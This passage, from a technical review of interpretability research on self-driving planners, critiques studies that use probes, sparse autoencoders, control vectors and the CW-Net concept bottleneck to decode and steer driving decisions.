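| – change of route | 20 of 23 | 12 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
| – speeding up | 4 of 15 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 18 |
| – slowing down | 4 of 5 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 9 |
| Recovery | 8 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| All cases | 36 of 59 | 37 of 58 | 40 of 64 |

(The three kinds of change add up to 34 of 50 for SMART, so the published table probably contains a small slip.)

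The decoded path changed as intended in a little over 60% of cases for each of the three networks. It is encouraging that the rates were nearly the same, because the networks are so different. The claim that correct forecasts lead to better plans has weaker support because it depends on only 34 recovery cases, 20 of which succeeded.

The grid may have influenced these numbers. If a car travelling at 10 m/s speeds up to 12 m/s, it gains four metres in two seconds, and both positions can fall in the same cell. But a cell border runs straight ahead from the car, so a small sideways shift can put it in a different cell. This could explain why behaviour cloning had many successful changes of route and few of speed. The grid can't be the whole explanation, though, because with reinforcement learning, speeding up worked more often than changing route.

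A bigger problem is the missing control, a count of how often random cells or random directions produced a change that would have passed as a success. Jeon and colleagues tried random cells for the other vehicle but report only a few examples. In two of them the ego path stayed as it was, and in another it became a zigzag, so random cells can also disturb the path. In Sokoban, random weights succeeded about 30% of the time in most of the tests. If the same were true here, about 18 of the 59 behaviour-cloning cases would have counted as successes with no meaningful change to the forecast. The true figure could be far lower, since the desired change was often quite specific.

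The control is especially important because the directions come from the probes for other vehicles, which are the weak ones. For behaviour cloning, the direction that is supposed to mean "this car will be in that cell" comes from a probe with an F1 score below 10%. It may mean something looser, such as "there is a car on the left". The ego path could respond sensibly to that too, without the network forecasting anything.

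### Which kinds of plan the probes reach

For driving, the evidence supports the claim that a plan can be decoded from the hidden layers, if a linear probe on the raw input is a fair comparison. In two networks that learned in very different ways, the ego vehicle's path up to four seconds ahead is easier to decode from the activations than from the input.

Jeon and colleagues' experiment does not show that the network uses a plan to drive. They changed a forecast about another car and checked the output of a second probe, whereas Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban agent's own plan and observed where the agent went. Jeon and colleagues' interventions did not change how any car in the simulator drove. When they write that the interventions reduce collisions "in the internal representations", they mean that the decoded paths no longer cross.

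The adaptiveness cases suggest decision-time planning but don't establish it. A path that moves away when another car's forecast crosses it could come from a network that checks its path against predicted consequences, or from one that has only learned to keep away from wherever other cars seem to be heading. The second network would be reacting much as the braking rule at the stop line responds to a change in the stored distance. Nobody has decoded two rival paths from a driving network and watched it drop one, the kind of change seen repeatedly in the Sokoban examples.

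Testing whether a network uses the decoded path to drive looks quite feasible, since Jeon and colleagues already have the probes, the networks and a simulator. They could add the ego probe's weights for a cell on the left to the ego vehicle's activations, leave its speed, its goal and all the other vehicles unchanged, and let the network drive. If the car goes left far more often than it does when they add random vectors of the same size, the network is using the decoded path to drive.

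## Which features do sparse autoencoders find, and do they steer the planner?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a layer's activations down into recurring patterns, or features, and researchers then work out what each one represents. Unlike a linear probe, it needs no labelled examples and isn't limited to what researchers think to look for, such as the car's position in three seconds. In 2026, two groups applied SAEs to end-to-end planners that propose many trajectories and score them. Both also changed individual features and measured the effect on the chosen trajectory, a step missing from the probing experiments on driving.

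### Why one activation can mix several concepts

ALVINN had so few hidden units that Pomerleau could inspect each one to see what it responded to. In larger networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by representing each concept as a direction across many units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this in small artificial networks.

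Suppose a layer has only two activations but stores three concepts:

| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| Red light | (1, 0) |
| Car ahead | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Wet road | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The first activation rises for a red light and falls for a car ahead or a wet road, so its value alone doesn't show which concept is present. To read a concept, one multiplies each activation by the matching component of that concept's direction and adds the products. With only a red light present, the activations are (1, 0), and the reading is 1 for the red light and −0.5 for each of the others. With a car ahead as well, the activations become (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for the light and the car are only 0.5 each. This kind of storage works well only if few concepts are present at once.

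### From activations to features and back

An SAE is a small second network that researchers train on the frozen activations of the first. Both driving studies mainly use a version that works in three steps:

1. Encode. Multiply the activations *x* by a table of learned weights *E*, which gives every feature a value.
2. Keep the *k* largest values and set all the others to zero, along with any negative ones.
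3. Reconstruct. Multiply each remaining value by that feature's learned direction and add up the results.

As a formula:

*z* = ReLU(TopK(*Ex*, *k*)), *x̂* = *Dz*

Here *z* holds the feature values, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, *D* holds the directions, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Training adjusts *E* and *D* to bring *x̂* as close as possible to *x*. Because only *k* features can contribute at a time, the SAE reconstructs *x* best if each feature captures a common pattern.

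In the example above, suppose the SAE has learned the three directions, *k* is 1 and the activations are (0.9, 0.1). The encoder gives 0.9 for the red light, −0.36 for the car and −0.54 for the wet road. The SAE keeps only the red light and reconstructs the activations as (0.9, 0). The 0.1 is lost, whether it was noise or information the network needed.

To undo superposition, an SAE should have more features than the layer has activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports that 16 to 64 times as many is typical for language models. The driving SAEs are much smaller relative to their layers. One has 384 features for a layer of 384 activations, and the group that trained the other settled on 256 features for a layer of about that width. An SAE of this size can't have separate features for more concepts than there are activations, so some of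 its features probably still mix concepts. There is a practical reason to keep it small, though. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan et al., 2026) studied networks that control robot arms and found that larger SAEs mostly gained features that never became active.

### Control vectors that speed up a forecast

A simpler way to find a useful direction is to compare activations from opposite cases. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) collected hidden activations for slow and fast road users, subtracted one set from the other, and reduced the differences to a single direction, called a control vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations should make the predicted motion faster, and subtracting it should make it slower.

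They tested this on three networks that forecast traffic from past movements, road maps and traffic lights. These networks receive no camera images and don't drive a car. In one example, speeding up a car that was about to turn right also changed its predicted route, and the new route still fitted the lanes.

They then refined the vectors with an SAE by taking differences between feature values instead of between raw activations. With the refined speed vector, a setting of −50 reduced the forecast speed by roughly 50%. The improvement over the plain vector was small, from 0.969 to 0.984 on a measure where 1 means that speed changes in perfect proportion to the setting.

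The vectors are also less specific than their names. The angle between the speed vector and the vector from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" was only 11 degrees, and 8 with the SAE. Taş and Wagner expected this, since vehicles move faster than pedestrians. But turning up "speed" also pushes the network almost directly towards "vehicle".

The vectors can correct a known bias. When the researchers roughly halved the future speeds in their test data, the average error of the best forecast was 3.27 metres. A setting of −50 reduced this error to 1.17 metres, and settings of −30 and −70 also reduced it.

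None of this requires the network to store future motion. Taş and Wagner add the vector where the network encodes past motion, so they may only be changing its estimate of how fast the vehicle has been going. Changing the stored distance to the stop line had the same kind of effect on the braking rule, which has no plan.

### Fifty proposals from one camera

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner that is easy to study. It receives one front-camera image, the last four seconds of the car's own motion, and a route instruction (left, right or straight on). The motion and the instruction set the starting values of a single query, which gathers information from the image in four stages. The network uses the finished query to generate 50 five-second trajectories. A scoring module rates each trajectory, and the planner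 picks the one with the highest score.

The planner has no object list, lane map or occupancy grid, so almost all the scene information it uses must pass through the query's 384 activations. On recordings of rare situations from Waymo's cars, its chosen path was on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's. GTRS, a larger planner discussed below, averaged 1.48 metres after training on the same data.

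The team trained an SAE on the query after each stage, with *k* set to 24, and grouped the last SAE's features by how often they were active in the same scenes. This gave four clusters of 27 to 64 features, which corresponded to left turns, right turns, driving straight slowly and driving straight fast. The team then assigned each scene to its most active cluster and recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy, although they had not used the instruction to form the clusters.

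This is a good check that the SAE can find a known quantity without labels, but it reveals little about planning. The instruction and the car's speed are both inputs, so finding them shows only that the query still contains them four stages later. Most scenes also have the same instruction, so always answering "straight on" would usually be right. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight on, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right, which is only possible if the instruction was "straight on" in about 78% to 89% of scenes.

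### How much comes from the image

Earlier experiments showed that planners can rely heavily on ego status and make little use of the cameras. To check for this, Gagvani and colleagues took 9,000 images and ran each one with all three instructions and two invented histories, one of a stationary car and one of a car cruising at 5.96 m/s. They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input:

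| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Route instruction | 26.1 |
| Car's own motion | 24.0 |
| Instruction and motion in combination | 16.9 |
| Image | 14.3 |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5 |

The image therefore plays a part in about a third of the variation. The 18.5% shows that the image's effect on the features depends on where the car is going and how fast. A network that merely copied its other inputs into the query would not show this effect.

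The exact shares depend on the test conditions. Comparing standing still with cruising makes the car's motion look important because the two are very different. Comparing 5 m/s with 6 m/s would have given motion a smaller share. A small share for the image could also be enough for good driving, since a red light may change only a few features in a few scenes but should determine whether the car stops in those scenes.

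### Painting in a red light

The team also edited the images while keeping the other inputs the same. A language model that can read images proposed a change that suited the scene, such as adding a pedestrian at a visible crossing, and an image editor made the change. From 1,000 scenes, this produced 615 edited images, including 193 with a green light changed to red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign.

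In one example, turning the lights red strongly changed a small set of features, and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. These interventions on the input show that the planner can respond to red lights and stop signs, but because the examples were selected, they don't show how often a red light led to a planned stop. The team also shows failures. In one, the editor placed a stop sign oddly, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. In another, a clearly visible stop sign barely changed the path.

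The editor can alter more than intended, so some features may respond to artifacts it leaves in the image rather than to the red light. Running the same images through the editor with an instruction irrelevant to driving, such as repainting a shop sign, would help show which features respond to the artifacts.

### Turning features up

Next, Gagvani and colleagues increased one feature at a time, reconstructed the query, and let the planner generate and score new trajectories. Feature 137 had the clearest effect on braking. At the highest setting, it raised average braking by 0.72 standard deviations, and braking increased in all 64 scenes where the feature was naturally most active. Feature 326 moved the end of the path sideways, in a consistent direction in 95% of its scenes.

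This is stronger evidence than Jeon and colleagues had, because it measures the planner's output trajectory rather than a second probe's reading. But it doesn't establish that feature 137 is part of a plan to brake. The feature belongs to the cluster for fast, straight driving, so increasing it may raise the planner's estimate of its current speed, which would also make the braking rule at the stop line brake harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues more generally that changing behaviour through an intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it.

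If the features had clear meanings, the two kinds of experiment should give consistent results. For example, a feature that becomes more active when a light turns red should make the car brake when researchers turn it up. Among the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, the effect on braking went in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between the size of the visual response and the effect on braking was 0.172, so the visual response accounts for about 3% of the variance in the braking effect.

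What a feature normally goes along with is also a poor guide to what it does. The team compared the two for 270 features:

| Property of the chosen path or the proposals | Features whose steering effect had the same sign as their natural association (%) |
|---|---|
| Spread of the 50 proposals | 61.5 |
| Sideways displacement | 59.7 |
| Braking | 56.7 |
| Curvature | 40.3 |

Fewer than half of the features that are active on sharp bends make the path bend more. One likely reason, which also applies to probes, is that a direction that is good for reading a property from the network isn't necessarily good for steering it. For sideways displacement, the correlation between association and effect was 0.686, so the features with the strongest associations were much more reliable than the 59.7% suggests.

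Finally, the team added a small network that used the features to correct the planner's scores for the 50 proposals. This reduced the average error by 3.44%, or about five centimetres. The same network reduced the error by 2.74% when given the raw activations instead of the SAE features, so most of the benefit came from having a second scorer. All of these tests, including the steering, were open-loop.

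### What the scores are trained to predict

A planner of this kind compares alternative paths by design, so there is no need to search its hidden layers for signs of them. These planners differ in what they base the comparison on.

In the planner built by Gagvani and colleagues, the score is an estimate of how far a trajectory will be from the human driver's. It measures resemblance, not consequences. It is also a rough estimate. If one ranks the 50 proposals by their true distance from the human path, the planner's choice comes 16.7th on average, while a random choice would come 25.5th. (Some of the proposals may be so alike that the order hardly matters.)

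*Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes GTRS, which NVIDIA developed with Fudan University. GTRS combines a fixed list of 8,192 or 16,384 trajectories with 100 new ones generated for each scene. Separate parts of the network, called scoring heads, rate the trajectories on different qualities, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. Scoring improved results on NAVSIM's hard scenes, where choosing among the 100 generated trajectories at random earned 25.6 points out of 100 and letting a scorer choose earned 36.7. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) relies on scoring alone and assembles an even denser set of candidates from separate lists of routes and speed profiles.

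The third planner, iPad, starts with a small set of proposals and refines them repeatedly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, train it to predict one overall score, which a simulator calculates for each proposal during training:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safe gap + 2 × comfort) / 12

When a car approaches slow traffic, a trajectory that hangs back might score 0.4 for progress and 1 for everything else, for a total of (2 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.75. A trajectory that closes in on the car in front without hitting it might score 1 for progress and comfort but 0 for the safe gap, for a total of (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.58. A trajectory that hits the car gets a total of zero, however fast and comfortable it was before the collision.

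If the network learned to predict these scores accurately, it would be choosing what to do based on the consequences, which is most of what decision-time planning requires. But the simulated traffic doesn't react to the ego vehicle, which is also true in NAVSIM's own tests. The planner also doesn't run the simulator while driving, so it has to estimate the result from its activations, and it may use any cue that correlated with good scores in training.

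### Car-ahead features and the traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard used SAEs to find out which cues GTRS and iPad use. They placed each SAE just before the scoring part, where the network has a separate set of activations for every candidate trajectory. This let them compare the features for a trajectory that brakes with those for one that drives on in the same scene.

Several GTRS features were active when there was a car ahead. They differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. To connect such features to the scoring heads, the researchers built what they call a circuit:

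1. Use gradients to estimate how much each feature affects each head.
2. For the features with the largest estimates, replace the feature's value with its average over the dataset and measure how much the head's score changes.
3. Keep only the connections that are strong compared with the strongest one for that head.

The second step actually intervenes on the feature. For example, if setting a car-ahead feature to its average value lowers a candidate's collision score from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is 0.3.

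The car-ahead features affected every head. This makes sense for progress and collisions, since the car in front limits how far the ego vehicle can safely go. The features influenced the collision heads much more strongly when the trajectory being tested would probably hit that car. This is some of the best evidence in either study that a score is based on the right information, because the influence depends on where the trajectory leads and not just on what is in view.

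One car-ahead feature, number 58, also affected the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, in which a close car in front often means that traffic is waiting at a junction. Relying on this correlation would be most dangerous for the first car to reach a red light, because it has no car in front to provide the cue. Removing the car ahead from the image while leaving the red light in place would test whether the network relies on it. The circuit analysis used only the ten scenes in which each feature was most active, so it shows that the connection exists, but not how much it matters in ordinary driving.

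In another scene, a feature associated with yellow markings at left turns was highly active, but it counted against the chosen trajectory, which went straight. The planner seems to have detected the option of turning left but gave going straight a better score.

The traffic-light head is also hard to interpret because it scores the absence of a violation, so its score is highest when there is no traffic light. Researchers therefore learn little from the scenes that strongly activate it and should study the low-scoring scenes instead. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future planners score violations directly.

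In iPad, removing the rear camera's image left the features unchanged, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the output back to that camera. They conclude that training gave the network no reason to use it. The design may be a simpler explanation. According to Guo and colleagues, iPad gathers image features around the places where its proposed trajectories would take the car. If the proposals all lead forwards, those places rarely appear in the rear view. In either case, the planner can't take account of a car approaching fast from behind if only the rear camera can see it.

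### Suppressing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by setting three features to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. The overall NAVSIM score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The planner became more cautious. Its score for staying on the road rose from 0.746 to 0.875 and its score for avoiding collisions from 0.918 to 0.972, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

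Part of the difficulty in judging this gain is that inserting an SAE changes the planner even if nobody touches a feature. The planner then receives the reconstruction in place of the original activations:

| Version of GTRS | Variation reproduced by the SAE (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| No SAE | – | 0.524 |
| 128 features, *k* = 32 | 98.1 | 0.418 |
| 256 features, *k* = 64 | 99.5 | 0.497 |
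| 1,024 features, *k* = 128 | 99.2 | 0.552 |
| 256 features, three of them suppressed | – | 0.593 |

When an SAE reproduced 98% of the variation in the activations, the planner's score still fell by a fifth, so the missing 2% must have included something important. A larger SAE raised the score 0.028 above the original planner's just by reconstructing the activations, for no obvious reason. Suppressing features raised it 0.069 above the original.

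The paper also does not mention using separate scenes to choose the features and to test the change. It reports results on "the NAVSIM evaluation dataset". If it used the same scenes for both, the gain is probably overstated, because features can look harmful in one set of scenes by chance. It would have been useful to compare the result with suppressing random sets of three features, and with a simple rule that favours slower candidates. Motzkus and Bernhard describe improved closed-loop behaviour, but their introduction lists NAVSIM as an open-loop benchmark.

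The experiment does show that these features influence which trajectory GTRS selects. This result doesn't depend on knowing what the features mean, because the researchers picked them for their effect on the scores.

### Labels that fit too easily

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the scenes in which it is most active. Motzkus and Bernhard add heat maps for individual features, but warn that these can mislead when a feature stands for the weather, the lighting or the layout of the whole scene. They also say that naming every feature isn't generally feasible. Their own labels show how uncertain naming can be. Two features highlighted the car ahead in the left and right halves of the input image. Motzkus and Bernhard took the halves to be two moments in time, but Li and colleagues describe the image as three camera views side by side.

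A convincing label also doesn't prove that the SAE found something the network had learned. Korznikov and colleagues fixed some parts of SAEs at random values and trained the rest on language models. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked about as well for making targeted changes to the model's output (0.73 compared with 0.72). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAE features from language models with random weights can get interpretability scores similar to those from trained models.

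In a further test, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check which ones an SAE recovered. In the more realistic version, four types of SAE all reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three found only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, which keeps the *k* largest values and is the type both driving studies rely on, found 43%. It mostly found common features and missed rare ones, which is a serious limitation for driving, where rare situations matter most. In the SAE of Gagvani and colleagues, 125 of the 384 features were active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes and were left out of the clustering.

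### Memorised scenes

A rare feature might represent an ambulance, or just one street that the car drove down several times. NAVSIM contains many moments from the same drives, and Motzkus and Bernhard worried that a large SAE would learn to recognise those drives instead of learning general features. This is partly why they chose 256 features over 1,024, although the larger version gave a better driving score. When comparing SAEs, they also penalised those whose features made it easy to identify which drive a scene came from.

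Swann and colleagues measured how common memorisation is in robot-arm networks. They labelled 30 features by hand as general or memorised, then trained a classifier to label the rest based on how often and how long each was active. In the network they studied most, the classifier labelled 97% of features as memorised when the network was trained on a small set of tasks, and 89% when it was trained on a larger, more varied set. They trained the classifier on very few examples, so the difference between the two figures is more trustworthy than either figure.

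The few general features had clear effects. Swann and colleagues tested two of them in closed loop with a simulated arm. One was normally active when the gripper was above an object and about to grasp it. When the researchers kept that feature high, the arm moved to the object and hovered over it without picking it up. The other was normally active while the arm carried an object to its destination. When they turned up the other feature, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, once pushing a basket out of the way.

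A similar test for driving would amplify a braking feature and let the car keep driving in a simulator, on roads that were not in the training data. If the feature represents an intention to stop, the car should stop at a sensible place and stay there. If it represents high speed, the car should brake at first and then settle at a lower speed. An open-loop test may not distinguish the two, because both begin with harder braking.

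## What happens when a planner must decide through named concepts?

In a concept bottleneck, engineers choose a short list of concepts, such as "close to cyclist", before training. The network learns to estimate how far each concept applies and to decide from those estimates alone, so it can't bypass them as it can bypass an auxiliary output. With a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, researchers have to work out what each feature means after training.

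The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026, applied this idea in a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2026) calls the network's explanations "causally faithful" because the concept values are the only input to the planner's final step. The main version does work this way, but that guarantees less than it seems to.

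### One layer replaced by two

The planner inside CW-Net is part of a modular pipeline, so its input is a description of the road users, map and route instead of camera images. It is a modified version of DriveIRL, which learned from 80 hours of expert driving through inverse reinforcement learning. This method learns a score, called a reward, that is higher the more a trajectory resembles what a human driver would do. The original planner works in four steps:

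1. **Generate.** A rule-based procedure draws 143 smooth trajectories to points along the route. A network pretrained to predict traffic adds three more, which makes 146 candidates.
2. **Encode.** The planner combines a summary of the scene with each candidate, which gives every candidate its own set of activations, *z*.
3. **Score.** A reward layer turns each set of activations into a reward.
4. **Choose.** The planner outputs the candidate with the highest reward.

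CW-Net changes only the third step. A concept classifier *C* turns each candidate's activations into a few concept values, and a new reward layer *R*′ computes the reward from those values:

- original planner: reward = *R*(*z*)
- CW-Net: reward = *R*′(*C*(*z*))

The team trained only the two new layers, giving equal weight to matching the concept values to human-readable labels and to selecting the trajectory the original planner would have chosen.

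One version learned eight concepts from 500,000 scenarios: turning left, turning right, going straight, stopped, slow, approaching a stopped vehicle, at an intersection, and within three metres of another vehicle. The other learned ten concepts from three million scenarios. Its concepts include pedestrians, cyclists, stop signs, traffic lights and pickup zones, but not stopped vehicles. Each scenario had 146 candidates, so the classifiers had 73 million and 438 million training examples respectively.

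### Concept accuracy and driving scores

The classifiers are not very accurate. On scenarios held out from training, mean accuracy was 54%, precision 23% and recall 77%. A classifier with this precision and recall would detect its concept in 77 of every 100 scenes that contain it, but would also report it in about 258 scenes that don't. The mean F1 score was 0.31, with 0.82 for "slow" and close to zero for "close to cyclist".

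Kenny and colleagues argue that a poorly recognised concept can be useful because it may reveal a distinction the planner fails to make. That is sometimes right, but the classifier could also have failed to extract information that the activations contain.

The driving hardly changed. In closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a public planning benchmark, the original planner did well except when starting from a stop:

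| Situation | Progress compared with a human driver | Drives without a collision | Distance from the human path after 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane, or slowing from high speed | Over 93% | Over 90% | Under 1 m |
| Starting from a stop | 74% | 81% | 1.2 m |

With CW-Net, every measure stayed within 1% of the original.

### Three puzzling stops on a test track

The team then put CW-Net in a Motional car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel and a screen showing the concept values.

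**The traffic cone.** The car kept stopping beside a cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the reason. But the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place with nearly the same speed and concept curves. (The two speed curves differed by 1.6 and the concept curves by 7.37, on a measure where random events differ by more than 200.)

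Removing the cone rules out the driver's explanation, but it doesn't prove that the stopped-vehicle concept caused the stop. Testing that would require holding the concept near zero inside the network and checking whether the planner still stopped the car. This would be unusually easy in CW-Net, because the concept is a single number for each candidate, but the track tests changed the scene instead.

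The car repeatedly stopped just before a pickup and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". After the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on, the value fell and the car drove off.

This case is weaker evidence than it looks. It used the eight-concept list, which has no entry for pickup zones, so the screen could not have supported the driver's guess even if the guess had been correct. Moving the car also changed its position on the road, so moving the parked vehicles would have been a cleaner test. Most importantly, this case used a different architecture, with the concept classifier running beside the original reward layer. The planner did not use the concept values, so "causally faithful" doesn't apply here.

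The car stopped for a cyclist every time, yet the cyclist concept stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and, rightly, began switching on self-driving only at lower speeds. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive cyclists as input, so the planner chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. The car stopped because a separate emergency system braked.

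This is the most valuable of the three results, because the car's behaviour looked perfectly safe. The low value was a warning, but it didn't show the cause. In the preprint, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) also suggested that the training data might have contained too few cyclists, or that one of the training methods hadn't worked. Any of these problems would produce the same reading.

The case also shows that the explanations cover only the planner, not the whole car. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account, Tomov (2026) writes that "if the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it", but also describes the stops involving cyclists, which no concept triggered.

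### Do the explanations help people?

In the first of two online studies, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched replays of the track cases. They chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if the scene were different, then answered again after seeing the concept values. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved their choice of reason, or at least their confidence in it. Those who improved more also tended to make better predictions. This study had no control group, but the preprint describes a separate study of 120 people that did. In that study, participants who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first belief than those who saw a generic explanation did (3.37 compared with 5.46 on average).

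The second study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. Of its 99 participants, 51 saw the concept values and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. The table gives the difference between the groups as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference in average scores divided by the typical spread between people:

| Question | Surprising clips | Unsurprising clips |
|---|---|---|
| What is the car taking in? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
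| Why is it doing that? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if the scene changed? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

The 0.61 means that a random participant with explanations would predict better than a random participant without them about two-thirds of the time. The effects for unsurprising clips were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Kenny and colleagues conclude that explanations do no harm in ordinary driving, but a drop of half a standard deviation in understanding deserves a larger study.

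A bigger problem is that, for safety, a human drove the car in the Las Vegas recordings while CW-Net ran in the background. The team picked surprising clips in which the human's driving happened to resemble the planner's odd behaviour on the track. Participants were therefore explaining and predicting movements that the planner had not caused. The study is decent evidence that people can understand the concept values and reason with them, but it can't show that the values explained what the car did.

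Neither study had people supervise a moving car. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports, based on the team's project page, that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages.

### What a concept value can carry besides its name

MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* quotes Kenny as saying that causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". In the main version, it guarantees that the scene can affect the choice only by changing a concept value, though that value may not mean what its name suggests.

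*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains that training a unit to predict its concept doesn't prevent it from encoding other information too, which is called information leakage. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire input. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures two kinds of leakage. In the first, a predicted concept carries more information about the final answer than the concept's true value does. In the second, two predicted concepts carry more information about each other than their true values do.

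Leakage could easily occur in CW-Net. "Close to a traffic light" is true whether the light is red or green. If the planner drives correctly at both, the colour must reach the reward layer, perhaps as a traffic-light value of 0.9 for red and 0.7 for green. The screen would show 90% or 70%, and a driver would take either number to mean that a light is nearby.

A more basic difficulty is how the planner tells its candidates apart. Kenny and colleagues define the concepts by scenario, for example "scenarios in which the car was at an intersection", and leave unclear whether the 146 candidates in one scene can have different labels. If they can't, a perfectly accurate classifier would give all 146 the same values and therefore the same reward, and the planner would have no basis for choosing. It could choose well only if the values differed in ways the labels don't account for. For example, if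 a lorry has stopped ahead, the stopped-vehicle value might be 0.74 for a candidate that brakes and 0.69 for one that drives on. The lorry is there in both cases, so the gap of 0.05 has to reflect something else about the two trajectories.

Labeling each candidate separately would only partly help. The eight concepts are three directions, two speeds and three yes-or-no concepts, which allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. With 146 candidates, some must have identical labels, and the planner would still have to rank those.

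*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as any accuracy beyond what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true concepts. By that standard, much of CW-Net's success in copying the original planner is probably leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists a small bottleneck among the proposed causes of leakage, and CW-Net's eight or ten values are very few for driving.

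A low leakage score doesn't always mean that a model uses its concepts, either. One model in *Measuring What Matters* scored almost zero because it predicted its answers from the image instead of from its concepts. The version of CW-Net in the parked-car case has the same structure.

### Correcting a concept

Some researchers think leakage is often worth having. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a network that used only the listed concepts would perform badly. He calls leakage benign if the network stays accurate and its answers still improve when people correct its concepts. This seems a sensible standard for driving, where no short list could cover everything that matters, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a person can reconstruct the decision from the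 names on the screen.

Correcting concepts also tests whether a network relies on their meaning. According to *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), replacing the predicted values with the true ones should improve the answers. One model it examined became less accurate instead, a sign that the predicted values had carried extra information that the correction erased. If CW-Net's candidates all share their scene's labels, this correction would leave it unable to choose between them.

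People usually correct only one or two concepts, which is riskier than correcting all of them. Suppose a car using the ten-concept planner approaches a stationary lorry. The planner wrongly predicts that the car is following a moving vehicle and that there is a stop sign, and it brakes because of the sign. If an engineer sees that there is no sign and sets that value to zero, the concepts become more accurate, but the car may now drive into the lorry because the planner still treats the lorry as moving.

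In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that the harm from correcting only some concepts can be arbitrarily large, however close a network comes to meeting the conditions Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for benign leakage. His training method, which reduces the error that remains after people correct every concept, did not reliably prevent this harm. Adding a training penalty whenever a further correction raised the error made the harm much rarer and smaller. Kenny and colleagues did not train CW-Net with such a penalty.

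### Is it still the same planner?

CW-Net differs from the original planner only in how it scores candidates. The team froze the parts that produce the candidates and activations, so both are the same in the two planners. The original reward layer could use every activation, while the new one receives eight or ten numbers and has learned to reproduce the original planner's choices.

Two planners can make the same choice for different reasons. For example, the original planner might brake behind a lorry because the gap is closing quickly, while CW-Net might brake because its stopped-vehicle value is high. Their behavior would differ only once the lorry began to roll forward.

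The wrapped planner and the original can have nearly equal driving scores and still act differently in the same scene. Two planners that each collide in 100 of 1,000 scenes have the same collision rate, even if they never collide in the same scene. The explanation for the stop at the cone describes the wrapped planner, so Kenny and colleagues go further than their evidence when they call it faithful to "the underlying planner". Running the original at the same spot would show whether it also stops there.

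This matters most to engineers who want to study a planner through the wrapper and then deploy the original. If they deploy the wrapped version, the explanations at least apply to the system that is driving.

### The grounds of a choice

Even with accurate concepts and no leakage, CW-Net would reveal little about how a plan forms, because the rule-based procedure draws nearly all the candidates before the classifier computes any concept value. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced DriveIRL, explains that simple methods generate and check the trajectories so that learning can focus on scoring them. The concept values cannot show whether the best way around an obstacle is missing from the 146 candidates.

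The screen shows only the chosen trajectory's values, but the planner chose it by comparing them with the values for the other 145 trajectories. A high stopped-vehicle value doesn't explain why the planner chose to brake if the value was just as high for driving on. Showing the values for the best rejected trajectory as well would make the explanation much more informative.

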